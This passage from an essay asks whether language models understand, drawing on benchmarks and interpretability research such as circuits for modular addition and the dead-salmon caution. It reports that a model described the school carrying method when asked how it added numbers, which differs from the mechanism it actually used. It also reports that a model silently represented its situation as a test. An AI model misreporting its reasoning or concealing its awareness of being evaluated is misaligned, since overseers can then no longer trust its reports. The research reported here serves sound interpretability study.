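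The models also did better when they could reason longer, though mostly on text and symbols. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 right answers fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

Demanding perfect consistency would be unfair. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the exam makes models look less reliable than they are on ordinary questions. People answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time on a single try, but nobody tested them on the variants or asked them the same question twice. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), researchers gave people everyday reasoning problems, such as where Chicago is if Ali is facing it and then turns right. When the researchers repeated the problems people had got wrong, people's second answers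 were only moderately consistent with their first.

### What researchers find inside

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding comes in degrees, and that the mechanisms inside a model determine how much of it there is. They describe three levels:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
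- State-of-the-world understanding keeps track of facts, including facts that change. Othello-GPT's record of the board is their main example.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with the rule behind them.

Their best example of the highest level is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. So 55 + 71 gives 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113. The researchers gave the network examples but not the rule. It soon memorised those examples but still failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it began to get almost all the new ones right.

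Nanda and colleagues found that the network had started treating each number as a turn around a circle. The number 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, or 175 degrees, and 71 is 226 degrees. Together they make 401 degrees, which ends 41 degrees past the starting point, at the position for 13. The network had learned a method that works for all 12,769 pairs of numbers. The training also penalised large parameters. Keeping the memorised answers increased that penalty, so the network gradually lost them.

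Ordinary language models are much less tidy. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at about 92, another computes the last digit, 5, and combining the two gives 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply instead described the school method of carrying the one.

Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised passages, crude shortcuts and real principles all run at once. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the logic of simple arguments correctly, but it can be overwhelmed by others that respond to how plausible the content is. As a result, the models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples and "vegetations" than one of the same form about apples and fruit.

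People make the same mistake, and much human thinking also relies on shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that explains more. That is true of people at their best, though most rarely do it.

Given this evidence, it makes more sense to ask how much a model understands about a particular subject than whether it understands at all. But the mechanism criterion is hard to apply to the practice of making promises, because there is no agreed account of how that practice works to compare with a network's mechanism.

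Researchers are also a long way from describing everything a large model does. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the Anthropic team that studies how models work internally used to aim for a full understanding of their mechanisms. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. According to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

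Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence that neurons are usually inactive, that short descriptions fit them and that researchers can predict when they will respond. Even if researchers understood every neuron, they would still have to explain how millions of them combine to predict that Maria will apologise.

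Explanations of this kind can also be illusions. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that the standard methods for studying networks can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks, whose parameters are random. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. Anyone who claims to have found the concept of a promise inside a model should at least check that the same method doesn't find it in an untrained one.

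### Rules that nobody can read

Even if the parameters of some future model contained the rules of human life, that alone wouldn't give people any understanding of those rules. At 3,000 numbers to a page, a trillion parameters would fill about 830,000 books of 400 pages. Someone could read one a day for 2,300 years and finish them all without learning anything about rules such as those for keeping promises.

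People could still use the model. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, contrasts two attitudes to models whose workings nobody can follow. One is that a good enough record of correct results justifies relying on such a model. The other is that researchers also have to examine how it works, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results. The first attitude is enough for a hospital that wants to know which reminder will bring the most patients to their appointments, but not for a psychologist who wants to know why people forget appointments.

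The simplest way to get rules out of a model is to ask it. Current models give fluent explanations of why people keep promises, and parts of those explanations are surely right. But the model that described carrying the one gave a textbook method instead of the method it had used. A model's explanation of promising could likewise come from what people have written about it, while its predictions come from something else.

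Researchers can also try to translate the activity inside a network into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a state of the network in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description contains enough information. They found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented its situation as a test without saying so. The training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked important findings by other means. So far the method describes what a network represents at a particular moment, such as a user's occupation, while a rule would have to cover many such moments.

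The remaining option is to question the model as Tom could question the oracle, changing one circumstance at a time and looking for a pattern in the answers. Unlike a human participant, a model can answer a million such questions without getting tired or remembering the previous one. But the answers are only as accurate as the model, and the search for a pattern can fail, as it did when researchers tried to recover a law of gravity from a network that predicted orbits.

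How much people could learn in this way depends on what the rules are like. If they are few and compact, as the argument's first premise supposes, researchers could eventually write them down, test them on people and teach them without the model. If social life is more like the countless special cases that Dreyfus and Dreyfus described, there may be no summary short enough for a person to hold in mind. People could then ask the model about any case, but they would have to ask again for each new one.
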